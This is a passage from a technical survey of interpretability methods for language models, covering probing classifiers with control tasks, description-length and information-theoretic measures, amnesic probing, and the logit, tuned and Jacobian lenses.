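A multilayer perceptron (MLP) has at least one hidden layer, so it can pick up non-linear patterns. The MLP and the LSTM probe have nearly the same number of weights, but the MLP receives one token's hidden state at a time, while the LSTM also uses the tokens before it. The two score about the same on grammatical errors, and Liu and colleagues concluded that the linear probe had been too weak to extract the information in the vectors. The LSTM does much better on great-grandparent phrases, which they took as a sign that ELMo's vectors lack some of the information and that the LSTM computed it from the other words.

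This reasoning leaves the MLP's own gain of 11 points unexplained. The MLP may have decoded a phrase label that ELMo stores in a non-linear form, or it may have learned to infer the label from the word and its neighbours. (Belrose and colleagues later answered a similar worry about the tuned lens by training it on the model's own predictions instead of human labels.)

### Random tags for every word

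Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe could learn without any help from linguistic structure. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and used it for every occurrence, so if *dog* was assigned "adverb", it was tagged as an adverb in every sentence. Because the tags are random, a probe can succeed on this control task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

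| Probe on ELMo's layer 1 | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, much smaller hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP gains 0.1 points over the linear probe on real tags and more than 21 points on random ones. It could easily have memorised the real tags, though this doesn't prove that it did. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way of restraining probes, but it left the MLP's selectivity at 4.1. Shrinking the hidden layer and training on fewer sentences both worked better.

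The choice was harder for a second task, finding the word that each word depends on in the parse tree. The control rule attached each word to itself or to the first or last word of the sentence. An MLP found 92.3% of the real links, compared with 89.0% for a bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words. But the MLP's selectivity was −0.7, while the bilinear probe's was 6.6. Hewitt and Liang accept that a researcher might still prefer an MLP for this task, because some syntactic information may be available only in non-linear form.

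Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang argued that a probe's accuracy depends on its own capacity to learn the task as well as on the representation it is given.

### Selectivity and the choice between layers

Hewitt and Liang then re-examined the best-known comparison of ELMo's layers. A linear probe tagged parts of speech slightly more accurately from layer 1 (97.2%) than from layer 2 (96.6%), but its selectivity was lower at layer 1 (26.0) than at layer 2 (31.4). They suggested that word identity, a strong clue to part of speech, is easier to recover from layer 1. If so, layer 1's higher accuracy may not mean that it represents parts of speech better.

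Layer 2's higher selectivity doesn't show that it represents them better either. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives control scores of 71.2% for layer 1 and 65.2% for layer 2, so layer 2's advantage comes entirely from word identity being harder to recover there. A layer that lost word identity but was otherwise unchanged would become more selective. Since word identity often fades with depth, selectivity tends to favour upper layers, so it is better suited to choosing between probes on one layer than to ranking layers.

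*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a related problem. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.5% on a part-of-speech control task, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, but a separate test had suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that a control score depends only on the probe. If it did, the probe should learn the control task's random tags equally well from any set of vectors.

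Some properties also inherently depend on memorisation. In Chinese, Li and Subramani found that a linear probe's selectivity for inflection in Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 0.12 at the bottom of the model to 0.44 at the top, while its selectivity for lexemes stayed at about zero throughout. This is probably because naming a word's dictionary entry mostly requires recognising the word, so a probe can learn arbitrary labels about as well as the real ones.

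### Measuring bits instead of errors

Accuracy doesn't measure how hard it is to extract the labels from the hidden states. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) replaced it with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. If the probe gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.014 bits when p is 0.99. The recipient also needs the probe, so the total must include the bits needed to send it.

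Voita and Titov calculated this total in two ways. The variational code charges for the probe's weights directly, with a discount for weights that don't need to be precise. The online code never sends the weights. The sender transmits a first block of t₁ labels at the full price, both sides train the same probe on it, and the sender uses that probe to encode the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue. With K possible labels, the cost is

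t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block, given a probe trained on all earlier blocks).

Suppose there are 1,000 labels of two kinds. The first 100 take 100 bits to encode. If the probe then gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 for the next 100 and 0.99 for the last 800, those blocks take about 15 and 12 bits, for 127 in total. For a task that the probe learns more slowly, with probabilities of 0.5 and then 0.9, the three blocks take 100, 100 and about 122 bits, or 322 in total. The two probes might be equally accurate after training on all the data, but the second needed more examples.

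Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech data, using an MLP with two hidden layers. Each cell gives the real task first and the control task second.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy | Variational code, kilobits | Online code, kilobits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

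At layer 0 the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, because the word alone determines its random tag, while the real tag of a word like *play* depends on context that layer 0 doesn't have. The random tags still take far more bits to encode, so description length shows that the real tags follow a simpler pattern. Voita and Titov count this disagreement between the two measures as a failure of accuracy, but the accuracies are what one would expect.

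Description length is also more stable than accuracy. With one random seed, the probe was more accurate on layer 1 than on layer 2 (97.48% against 97.31%), and with another it was less accurate (97.38% against 97.48%). The description length was clearly shorter for layer 1 with all five seeds.

Selectivity had favoured layer 2 on the same task. The results conflict because selectivity subtracts the control score, not because of the switch to bits. Subtracting the real task's variational code length from the control task's gives 385 kilobits at layer 1 and 509 at layer 2, which would put layer 2 ahead again.

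Voita and Titov also repeated the edge-probing comparison between ELMo and a version with random weights above layer 0. For part of speech at layer 1, the variational code was 209 kilobits for the trained network and 273 for the random one. The probe made almost twice as many errors with the random network, although accuracy differed by only about two points (97.8% for the trained network and 95.7% for the random one). For coreference at layer 2, the two codes gave opposite results. The variational code was slightly shorter for the random network (54 kilobits against 57), while the online code was clearly shorter for the trained one (55 against 65). Description length removes much of the noise in accuracy, but it still depends on the probe, the data and the coding method.

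### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the distinction between finding a property and learning the task. They defined the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between the labels T and the hidden states R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about a label before looking at the hidden state, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can calculate H(T | R) exactly, but a probe's average loss in bits per label can't be lower than it, apart from sampling error. Subtracting that loss from H(T) therefore gives a minimum for the mutual information. For English parts of speech in multilingual BERT, H(T) was 3.61 bits and the best probe's loss was 0.23, so the hidden states carry at least 3.38 bits about each tag. A probe with a loss of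 0.5 would have given a minimum of only 3.11. On this view there is no reason to deliberately weaken a probe, because the strongest one always gives the closest estimate.

The same argument has an awkward consequence. BERT computes its hidden states from the sentence, so they can't hold more information about the labels than the sentence does. Two different sentences also almost never produce exactly the same vector. In principle, then, a powerful enough decoder could recover the whole sentence from one token's hidden state and work out its grammar from scratch. (This ignores the limited precision of computer arithmetic.)

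If so, every contextual layer contains all the information the sentence provides about part of speech. Layer 0 contains less because each vector there carries no information about the other words. Layers 4 and 10 therefore have the same mutual information with the part-of-speech labels. If a probe scores higher on layer 4 than on layer 10, it must be because that probe can extract the labels more easily from layer 4 with the training data it has.

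The experiments show that practice falls far short of this ideal. Pimentel and colleagues compared multilingual BERT with fastText, a set of static word vectors, in eleven languages, choosing the best of 50 probes for each estimate. BERT gave the higher estimate of part-of-speech information in only five languages. In Turkish, its estimate was 0.13 bits lower than fastText's. The actual information can't be lower, because BERT's vectors also reveal which word is present. Pimentel and colleagues attribute such results to limited training data.

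For dependency labels, BERT did better than fastText in every language. The largest gain, 12% of the total uncertainty, was in English. There, fastText left 1.00 bit of uncertainty about each label and BERT left 0.45, so BERT removed more than half of the remaining uncertainty, although the 12% figure makes the contribution of context look small.

Pimentel and colleagues also questioned penalising memorisation, which is a large part of learning a language. Hewitt and Liang had noticed that their MLP often tagged singular names such as "Environmental Systems" as plural, apparently because of the final *s*. They took this as a sign that less selective probes could be less faithful to the model. Pimentel and colleagues replied that the MLP made fewer errors overall, so it was less likely to mislead.

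The two sides ended up closer than this exchange suggests. Pimentel and colleagues recommend that researchers study how easy a property is to extract, but admit that they have no definition of ease. Description length is one candidate. *Pareto Probing* (2020), partly by the same researchers, proposes another, plotting accuracy against complexity for many probes and keeping those that no other probe beats on both. Pimentel and colleagues had also proposed replacing control tasks with control functions, which strip information such as context from the hidden states before probing. Belinkov reports that *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2020) found the two kinds of control almost equivalent in theory and in experiments.

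### Learning the labels from neighbouring words

Control tasks test whether a probe can memorise words, but a token's contextual hidden state also contains information about the surrounding words. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, trained probes with 64 hidden units to predict a token's neighbouring words from its hidden state. In BERT-base, the probes identified the next word 62.3% of the time at layer 3 and the previous word 51.2% of the time at layer 2, compared with about 12% or less at layer 0.

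A probe may instead score well because the hidden state contains information about neighboring words. If *the* and *dog* can be recovered from BERT's hidden state at *old* in "The old dog slept", a probe could learn that a word between the two is usually an adjective, even if BERT has no such category. Kunz and Kuhlmann argue that a study should rule out this explanation before concluding that a layer contains linguistic structure, and that none of the usual baselines can do so. Control tasks don't address the problem because a control tag depends only on the word itself. Random networks mix in context, but they may preserve it less well than trained ones.

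The explanation is most convincing for labels that depend on adjacent words. Accuracy was at most 24.2% for words two positions away and 14.7% for words three away. The explanation is therefore less convincing for ELMo's dependency scores, which fell only modestly over much longer distances.

### Removing a property from BERT

None of these measures can show whether a model uses the property. Elazar and colleagues designed amnesic probing, their removal test on BERT, to find that out. Suppose a linear probe recovers the property from a single direction w of length 1. Projecting the hidden state h away from that direction gives

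h′ = h − (w·h)w,

and the probe can no longer tell the classes apart. A new probe may still find the property along another direction, so Elazar and colleagues trained one, projected its directions away too, and repeated this until a linear probe did barely better than always guessing the most common label. The procedure is known as iterative nullspace projection (INLP).

Removing information from a hidden state tests whether the model's prediction depends on it, which a probe's accuracy does not show. In the model with three-number hidden states, only the first coordinate distinguishes *dog*, (1, 1, 0), from *Mary*, (−1, 1, 0). Removing it turns both states into (0, 1, 0), so a probe can no longer separate common nouns from names, but the logits stay the same. Removing the second coordinate instead would reduce all the logits to zero.

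Elazar and colleagues removed six properties from BERT-base's 768-dimensional final hidden states. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, the model correctly predicted about 94% of words in unmasked text.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction, random directions removed | Word prediction, property removed |
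|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 738 | 76.0 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.5 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Phrase starts | 36 | 85.1 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| Phrase ends | 22 | 83.1 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Probe accuracy was a poor guide to how much removing a property harmed word prediction. Probes were most accurate on named entities, but removing named-entity information did much less harm than removing part-of-speech information. Elazar and colleagues found that the rank correlation between probe accuracy and this harm was only about 0.09 in absolute value.

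That figure is based on six properties and does not account for the random comparison. Removing 738 random directions is enough to ruin word prediction, so most of the 87-point drop for dependency labels shows little about dependencies. Counting only the loss beyond the random comparison raises the correlation in these results to nearly 0.6. The phrase boundary result is better evidence than the correlation, because BERT's output step predicts words slightly better when phrase boundary information is removed.

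INLP can also remove other information that happens to correlate with the property. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues supplied the correct labels alongside the altered hidden states and retrained the output step. Word-prediction accuracy recovered to at least 92.7% for every property except dependency labels, where it reached only 73.8%, evidently because INLP had removed other information along with the dependency labels.

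When the words to be predicted were masked, as in most of BERT's training, accuracy started at 57.0%. Removing coarse part-of-speech information reduced it to 33.3%, while removing random directions reduced it only to 54.6%. Removing part of speech lowered accuracy most on function words. Accuracy fell from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners, but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. In one sentence, the prediction changed from *and* to *rotate*.

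Elazar and colleagues also removed properties from one layer at a time and let the remaining layers run as usual. On unmasked text, removing coarse part of speech lowered word-prediction accuracy most at layer 11, by about 41 points more than removing random directions did. On masked text, the removal had the largest effect around layer 3 and at layer 12. A probe on unmasked text recovers part of speech with over 80% accuracy from every layer, so its scores would not have revealed these differences between layers.

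A small effect from removing a property at a low layer is hard to interpret, because later layers can compute the property again. When part of speech was removed from any of the first seven layers on unmasked text, probes on the later layers recovered it with accuracy only 6 to 13 points below normal. BERT may therefore need part of speech even if removing it from layer 2 does little harm.

### Better ways to remove a property

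Amnesic probing depends on removing the whole property and nothing else. INLP removes only what a linear classifier can find, so later layers may still use the property in another form. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) raises a more basic objection. A probe can rely on features that are only correlated with the property, in which case projecting away the probe's directions removes the wrong features.

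*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reruns the method with two removal techniques that alter the hidden states less. Mean projection removes the directions along which the classes' average vectors differ. For 12 coarse part-of-speech tags, that is at most 11 directions, whereas INLP removed 264. LEACE is designed to prevent any linear classifier from predicting the property while changing the hidden states as little as possible. In two settings, both methods passed the comparison with random removal and INLP did not. The INLP results for dependency labels and fine part of speech, which required removing most of BERT's dimensions, are therefore the least secure of the six.

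*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, also warns that imperfect removal of information confounds causal conclusions. It describes activation patching along a probe's directions as a complementary test. The researcher replaces the part of a hidden state that lies along those directions with the corresponding part from another input. This tests whether changing the information is enough to change the model's behaviour, whereas deletion tests whether the model needs the information.

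### What probing can still establish

Belinkov's review gives further reasons to separate encoding from use. In one experiment it describes, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it couldn't help with the task. Probes could still recover the property. But Lovering and colleagues found that models were more likely to make predictions consistent with a property when it had a short description length. Ease of extraction may therefore be evidence of use, even though high accuracy alone isn't.

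Defenders of probing mostly make this more limited claim. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) describes the aim as measuring how easily a classifier can decode a property, whereas an ordinary classifier is built to perform as well as possible. Layer-by-layer findings have also had some practical use. Evidence that lower layers handle local information led Cao and colleagues to build a faster question-answering model, in which the lower layers process the question and the passage separately.

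Belinkov concludes that probes can't easily support absolute claims about a representation's quality, but that with good controls they can show whether a property is easier to extract from one representation than from another. For claims that a model uses a property, he recommends an intervention. He suggests choosing controls to suit the question rather than expecting every study to run them all. By that standard, the early results on ELMo and BERT are still useful evidence of where labels are easy to extract, but much weaker evidence of where the models compute or use them.

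Control tasks have since become routine. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) uses them to check its MLP probes on BERT and a Llama model, and finds much lower accuracy on random labels in all five of its tasks. *Where meaning lives* (2026) uses selectivity as its main measure for comparing layers, although this can favour layers that have lost word identity.

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) changes the test data instead. Some of its probes predict how common a two- or three-word sequence is, and are tested only on sequences absent from the training set. Memorising random values for the training sequences therefore doesn't help at test time, but a probe trained on the real values can still generalise because all the individual words appear in the training set.

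## The logit lens and the tuned lens, 2020–2023

Liu and colleagues trained a new output step for each layer of ELMo. The logit lens uses the output step a model already has, so it needs no training. A writer who goes by the name nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post mainly concerns the largest version of GPT-2, which has 48 layers, hidden states of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. If h(ℓ) is a token's hidden state after layer ℓ and W is the output matrix, the logit lens computes

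softmax(W norm(h(ℓ))),

where norm is the normalisation that GPT-2 applies just before its output matrix. At the last layer, the result is the model's actual prediction.

GPT-2 also uses W to embed its input tokens. A token's starting vector is its row of W plus a vector for its position, so at layer 0 the lens mostly returns the input token. In "The old dog slept", the hidden state at *old* therefore decodes to *old* at layer 0 and to a guess at the next word at the final layer. Nostalgebraist wanted to know whether the states in between would decode to anything sensible.

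### Early guesses in GPT-2

The lens's guesses converge on the model's final prediction, even when that prediction is wrong. One test passage came from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "GPT-3, an", the early guesses included *enormous* and *massive*, where the abstract has *autoregressive*. Given the first three letters of that word, the lens completed it as *autoreceptor* before it reached *autoregressive*. After "model with 175", where the correct word was *billion*, the top guess was *million* in some earlier layers and a comma in the final layer.

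Nostalgebraist described a general trend with three phases, though some were sometimes missing. The very early layers sometimes gave nonsense, later layers gave "shallow guesses" (words of the right part of speech or register), and layers after that gave better guesses. By the middle layers, the model's eventual choice was often among the leading candidates, even if it wasn't yet first.

Nostalgebraist gave two reasons why the output matrix was useful at layer 20 even though it was trained for layer 48. One was residual connections, which tend to keep the same coordinates in use throughout the network. The other was weight decay, a training penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which favours gradual change. For example, if one layer makes a change of size 1, the penalty is 1² = 1, but if ten layers each make a change of 0.1, the total penalty is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. Both explanations are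 plausible, but Nostalgebraist didn't test either in the post.

### The part of speech of the next word

The remark about parts of speech concerns the next word, whereas a part-of-speech probe labels the current one. *Enormous* has the right part of speech only because the next word in the abstract is also an adjective. The phase of shallow guesses therefore can't be compared with the layer at which such a probe does best. Probes on ELMo and BERT could tag most words correctly from layer 0 alone, while GPT-2's early layers could still give nonsense when read through the lens.

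The closest probing equivalent is a classifier for the next word's part of speech, like the one Belinkov and colleagues trained on a translation decoder. Even this classifier would measure something different from each layer's top guess. Suppose a layer assigns one noun a probability of 30% and spreads the other 70% over hundreds of adjectives. The top guess is a noun, although adjectives have the higher total probability. A fairer test would add up the probabilities for each part of speech and compare the totals with the tag of the actual next word.

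Nostalgebraist reported impressions from a few passages, not a count of this kind. The examples suggest that a guess can have the right part of speech before it otherwise fits the context, since *massive* can't directly follow *an*.

### The disappearing input

The post's most surprising claim was that GPT-2 discards its input almost at once. The readout after the first layer was already closer to the final prediction than to the input token, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Nostalgebraist had expected the layers to change gradually from resembling the input to resembling the output.

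This made one example hard to explain. The text's first sentence noted that people who say *plasma* sometimes mean a state of matter. The second began "Other times, when people say", and GPT-2 correctly predicted *plasma* next, but the word ranked low in the readout until the last few layers. To copy the earlier *plasma*, the model must have kept some record of it that the lens hadn't shown.

Nostalgebraist softened the claim in an addendum after two commenters suggested also measuring the divergence from the input. The Kullback–Leibler divergence changes when the two distributions are swapped, so it isn't a distance. At layer 0, nearly all the probability is on the input token and almost none is on the likely next words, which makes the divergence from the final prediction very large. With the input as the reference, the jump after the first layer was still there but much smaller. The input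 token's rank often stayed in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000. The first *plasma* was preserved very well at its own position, which might be how later layers can copy it. But Nostalgebraist found no consistent rule, since in the other passage the pieces of *GPT* were not preserved as well and three commas behaved differently from one another.

Both measurements depend on W. One commenter proposed training a linear model on each layer to reconstruct the input token, which would also detect information that W doesn't decode. Later probes of this kind suggest that much of this information survives. Li and Subramani recovered a word's dictionary entry through much of the depth of large left-to-right models, but less accurately in the upper layers.

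The first layer also seems special because, when Belrose and colleagues removed each layer of the left-to-right model Pythia 6.9B in turn, only removing the first seriously damaged its predictions. Another commenter had suggested that the jump occurs because the starting vector reflects a single word, while the first layer can draw on all the preceding text.

### Models on which the logit lens fails

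How well the logit lens worked depended heavily on the model. In 2021 nostalgebraist tried it on GPT-Neo, an open family of models similar to GPT-3, and got little useful information. Also running each hidden state through the model's last layer before decoding it helped only partly. On one passage, Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens produced no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21.

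The logit lens fails differently on BLOOM and OPT 125M. In more than half of their layers, its top guess is often the input token instead of a plausible next word. Nostalgebraist saw nearly the opposite in GPT-2, where the input token disappeared from the guesses, so that disappearance can't be a general property of left-to-right models.

The lens can also be biased. Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability of each vocabulary item over a large sample of text, once for the lens at a given layer and once for the model's final output. If the lens gave an earlier and less certain version of the same predictions, the two averages should be about the same. In GPT-Neo-2.7B they differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. The difference would be 4 bits if, for example, the lens gave every word a sixteenth of its usual probability and put the rest on tokens the model almost never predicts. For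 comparison, the average final outputs of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by 0.0068 bits.

A rational observer's beliefs shouldn't change in a direction that someone can predict in advance. If the lens always gives *the* too little probability at layer 10, anyone can predict that this probability will rise in later layers, whatever the text. Such a bias makes it hard to interpret the lens's sequence of guesses as a belief that the model updates rationally from layer to layer.

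### An affine map for each layer

Belrose and colleagues derived the tuned lens from what the logit lens leaves out. The final hidden state is h(ℓ) + R, where h(ℓ) is the hidden state at layer ℓ and R is the sum of everything the later layers add. The logit lens sets R to zero. If the later layers add roughly the same vector to every hidden state, training will have fitted the output step to states that include that vector, and an early state without it may decode to nonsense.

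Their first correction replaces R with a constant vector b(ℓ), learned separately for each layer. The second deals with changes in the coordinates themselves. A few coordinates in a transformer often vary far more than the rest, and they are not the same at every layer. Even without these coordinates, the patterns of variation at two layers differ more the further apart the layers are. The tuned lens therefore also learns a matrix A(ℓ), and computes

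softmax(W norm(A(ℓ)h(ℓ) + b(ℓ))).

Multiplying by a matrix and adding a constant is an affine map. Training starts with A(ℓ) as the identity matrix and b(ℓ) as zero, which reduces the formula to the logit lens.

In the earlier example with three-number states, exchanging coordinates left the logit lens with equal probabilities for all three words. The matrix A can exchange the coordinates back, which restores the original probabilities without changing W.

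Training adjusts A(ℓ) and b(ℓ) to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's. In the example, the divergence is about 0.83 bits before the correction and zero afterwards. Training uses no human labels and keeps the model's weights frozen.

Keeping W greatly reduces the number of weights to train. For the largest GPT-2, a new output matrix would need 50,257 × 1,600 weights, or about 80 million, for each layer. The tuned lens needs 1,600 × 1,600 per layer, or about 2.6 million, plus the 1,600 numbers in b. Over 48 layers, new output matrices would have more than twice as many weights as GPT-2. Belrose and colleagues also found that a new output matrix took considerably more training than an affine map and often predicted worse, which suggests that Liu and colleagues' small training set may have been a handicap. Belrose and colleagues trained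 a complete tuned lens in less than an hour on a machine with eight graphics processors.

In models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every depth and far less bias. A map trained for one layer usually worked almost as well on nearby layers, so the coordinates seem to change gradually from layer to layer. Maps trained on LLaMA 13B also worked well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it.

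The tuned lens also made it possible to measure prediction depth, the number of layers after which a model's top guess stops changing. Prediction depth roughly corresponds to the expected layer in probing, but it applies to single predictions rather than a whole task. On all eleven tasks that Belrose and colleagues report for Pythia 12B, examples the model learned later in training tended to have greater prediction depth, with correlations from 0.16 to 0.66.

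### What the training target prevents

Hewitt and Liang showed that a probe can learn a task from its labels without relying much on the hidden states. Belrose and colleagues argue that they remove the incentive for this by training the tuned lens to match the model's final output distribution. If the model gives the true next word a final probability of 0.2, a lens that gave it 0.9 would predict the text better but score worse, because its target is 0.2.

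This protects against the lens learning things the model never computes, but the lens can still produce a prediction at an earlier layer than the model does. If a layer represents *Mars* and later layers use that to produce *red*, the lens can learn to map *Mars* to *red* itself, and its training favors doing so. The software's documentation, *Tuned Lens*, describes the output as "the best prediction that can be made" from an intermediate state. This is more cautious than calling it the prediction the model has reached by that layer, and it fits the training method better.

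### Testing the lens by changing hidden states

Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the tuned lens relies on the same information as the model. They searched the hidden states for the direction whose removal changed the lens's output the most, then repeated the search among directions at right angles to those already found. They removed a direction by setting the state's component along it to its average value. Setting the component to zero, as in amnesic probing, can produce states unlike any the model normally handles.

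They then removed the same directions from the model's own hidden states and ran the remaining layers. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's effect on the lens and its effect on the model was 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens and little effect on the model, but even the directions with the least effect on the lens had some effect on the model.

A second test checked whether the lens's output and the model's output changed in the same way. The researchers replaced a hidden state's components along the ten most influential directions with those from another text. In Pythia 160M, the resulting changes in the two outputs were more alike in later layers, and somewhat more alike for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

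These tests are stronger evidence than low perplexity, because a lens that relied on irrelevant correlations would fail them. But they can't rule out that the lens computes an answer before the model does. If the lens and the model both depend on a *Mars* direction to produce *red*, removing that direction changes both outputs, whether or not the model has already computed *red* at that layer.

### The Jacobian lens

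Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic observed this problem in a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They compared readouts on a question whose answer, *red*, required the model to identify *Mars* first. The tuned lens gave *red* from 38% of the way through the model onwards. Their own method, the Jacobian lens, gave *color*, then *Mars*, then *red*. The logit lens also gave *Mars* and *red*, but only fragments of words in the lower layers.

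A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here it records how much each coordinate of a final hidden state changes in response to a small change in each coordinate of an earlier one. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these tables over 1,000 short texts, and over the effects on the same position and every later position. The result is one matrix J(ℓ) for each layer, and the readout is

softmax(W norm(J(ℓ)h(ℓ))).

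In the three-number example, J would be the coordinate swap, so the lens would recover the right answer without training on predictions.

| Readout | Applied to h before the output step | How researchers obtain it | Words the output concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | nothing | – | the next token |
| Tuned lens | Ah + b | training on the model's final predictions | the next token |
| Jacobian lens | Jh | averaging derivatives | the next token and later ones |

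To test whether the model used the words the lens found, the researchers edited them. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answered 8, and the lens found *spider* in the middle layers. When they swapped the component for *spider* with the one for *ant*, the answer changed to 6. Swaps like this produced the expected new answer on 70% of 50 two-step questions.

They also found that in the first third of the model, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from the constant b. Without it, the two readouts were nearly identical. Because b is the same for every input, the better predictions at those depths are weak evidence of what the layer had computed. This result is for Sonnet 4.5, and b's share of the advantage could be different in the smaller models that Belrose and colleagues studied.

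The tuned lens was the best of the three lenses at predicting the model's next token, and the Jacobian lens was the worst. The Jacobian lens did best on six sets of prompts designed to involve a known intermediate word that was in neither the input nor the expected output. The tuned lens is trained to predict the output, so it is bound to do poorly on these prompts.

### Why derivatives might work better

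*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned from an outside researcher, offers an explanation that treats the tuned lens as a form of regression. When a model processes text about basketball, its later layers usually compute many related ideas, and a regression picks those up as well. A derivative measures the effect of a change too small to trigger that later processing, so it stays closer to what the hidden state already contains.

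The distinction may be less clear than this suggests. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) interprets the averaged Jacobian as a way of fitting a function from a hidden state to the average of the final states at that position and later ones. The statistician Charles Stein proved that a function's average derivative equals the slope of a linear regression when the inputs are normally distributed. Real hidden states have a few very large coordinates and are not normally distributed, so averaging derivatives and fitting a regression can still give different results. But part of the Jacobian lens's advantage could come from including later words in its target rather than from using derivatives. As evidence, the review notes that versions of the lens restricted to the current position scored only slightly better than the logit lens.

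The reviewer replicated the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, but expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce false positives. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists similar limits: the Jacobian lens mostly works one token at a time, is noisy in early layers, and shows little more than the model's output in the last layers. Some of the noise in early layers may come from the method. The R-Lens, a variant described in *U-Space* (2026), limits the errors that build up when computing derivatives through many layers and gives clearer readouts from earlier layers.

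### Grammar outside the readout

Gurnee and colleagues' most relevant result for a comparison with linguistic probes is that a model can respect a word's part of speech without the name of that category appearing in the readout. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in which the next word should be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, it answered *unacceptable*, but neither *adjective* nor *adj* appeared among the top ten readouts anywhere in the passage. When they asked for the next word's part of speech instead, words for "adjective" appeared in the readouts as the model read the same passage.

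They tested only a few examples of this kind, but other results support the same conclusion. Sets of about 25 token directions from the Jacobian lens never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the hidden states. The researchers also examined features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits hidden states into many separate features. Most of these features didn't align with the token directions, and the ones that didn't were mainly low-level syntactic and bookkeeping features.

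Removing the strongest token directions brought accuracy on two-step questions close to zero but hardly affected the model's judgements of grammaticality. This is good evidence that a lot of grammatical processing doesn't depend on the words that a readout shows. Linguistic probes would therefore still be needed even with a better lens.

Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, found a similar gap in a model built and trained so that its units would be easy to interpret. Most feed-forward units responded selectively to a recognisable kind of input, but only about half wrote something to the hidden state that decoded to a category of words. Abstract concepts were the hardest to name in the middle layers and became decodable only near the top. Oskin also reports that a tuned lens revealed the computation behind a prediction several layers earlier than the logit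 lens did. Given the results from Sonnet 4.5, it would be worth checking how much of this difference arose because the tuned lens inferred the prediction before the model had computed it.

### Two research communities

Probing and the logit lens developed largely in separate communities. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist presents the logit lens observation as one not seen elsewhere and describes other work on transformers as mostly about attention. Probing researchers sometimes described earlier work similarly. In *How Does BERT Answer Questions?*, van Aken and Löser (2019) said previous research was mainly concerned with attention weights, then trained probes on BERT's hidden states. But by the time of nostalgebraist's post, Tenney, Liu, Voita and their colleagues had published layer-by-layer studies of hidden states.

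One commenter on the post proposed reconstructing the input with a linear model for each layer, and nostalgebraist welcomed this as a great idea. The proposal describes a probe, although nobody in the comments uses the term. Another commenter quoted Voita and colleagues' finding that masked models lose a token's identity and then recover it.

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, explain how this separation came about. Natural language processing researchers had studied the internals of neural networks since about 2016, and from 2018 they had their own workshop, BlackboxNLP. "Mechanistic interpretability" began in 2020 as a name for research on image models, and its community turned to language models in 2021. Many of its members came from outside language research, often drawn by concern about risks from AI. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on forums such as LessWrong,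 in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops, where many language researchers never saw it.

The older community complained that the newer one was reinventing its methods. Much of Saphra and Wiegreffe's evidence for this is social media posts, which show that people were annoyed but not how often the reinvention happened. They note that popular introductions to mechanistic interpretability often started their reading lists in 2021 or 2022, after most of the debate about probes. They count the logit lens as a kind of probe designed to follow the model's own processing, and report that it has been criticized, like earlier probes, for giving an incomplete account of causes.

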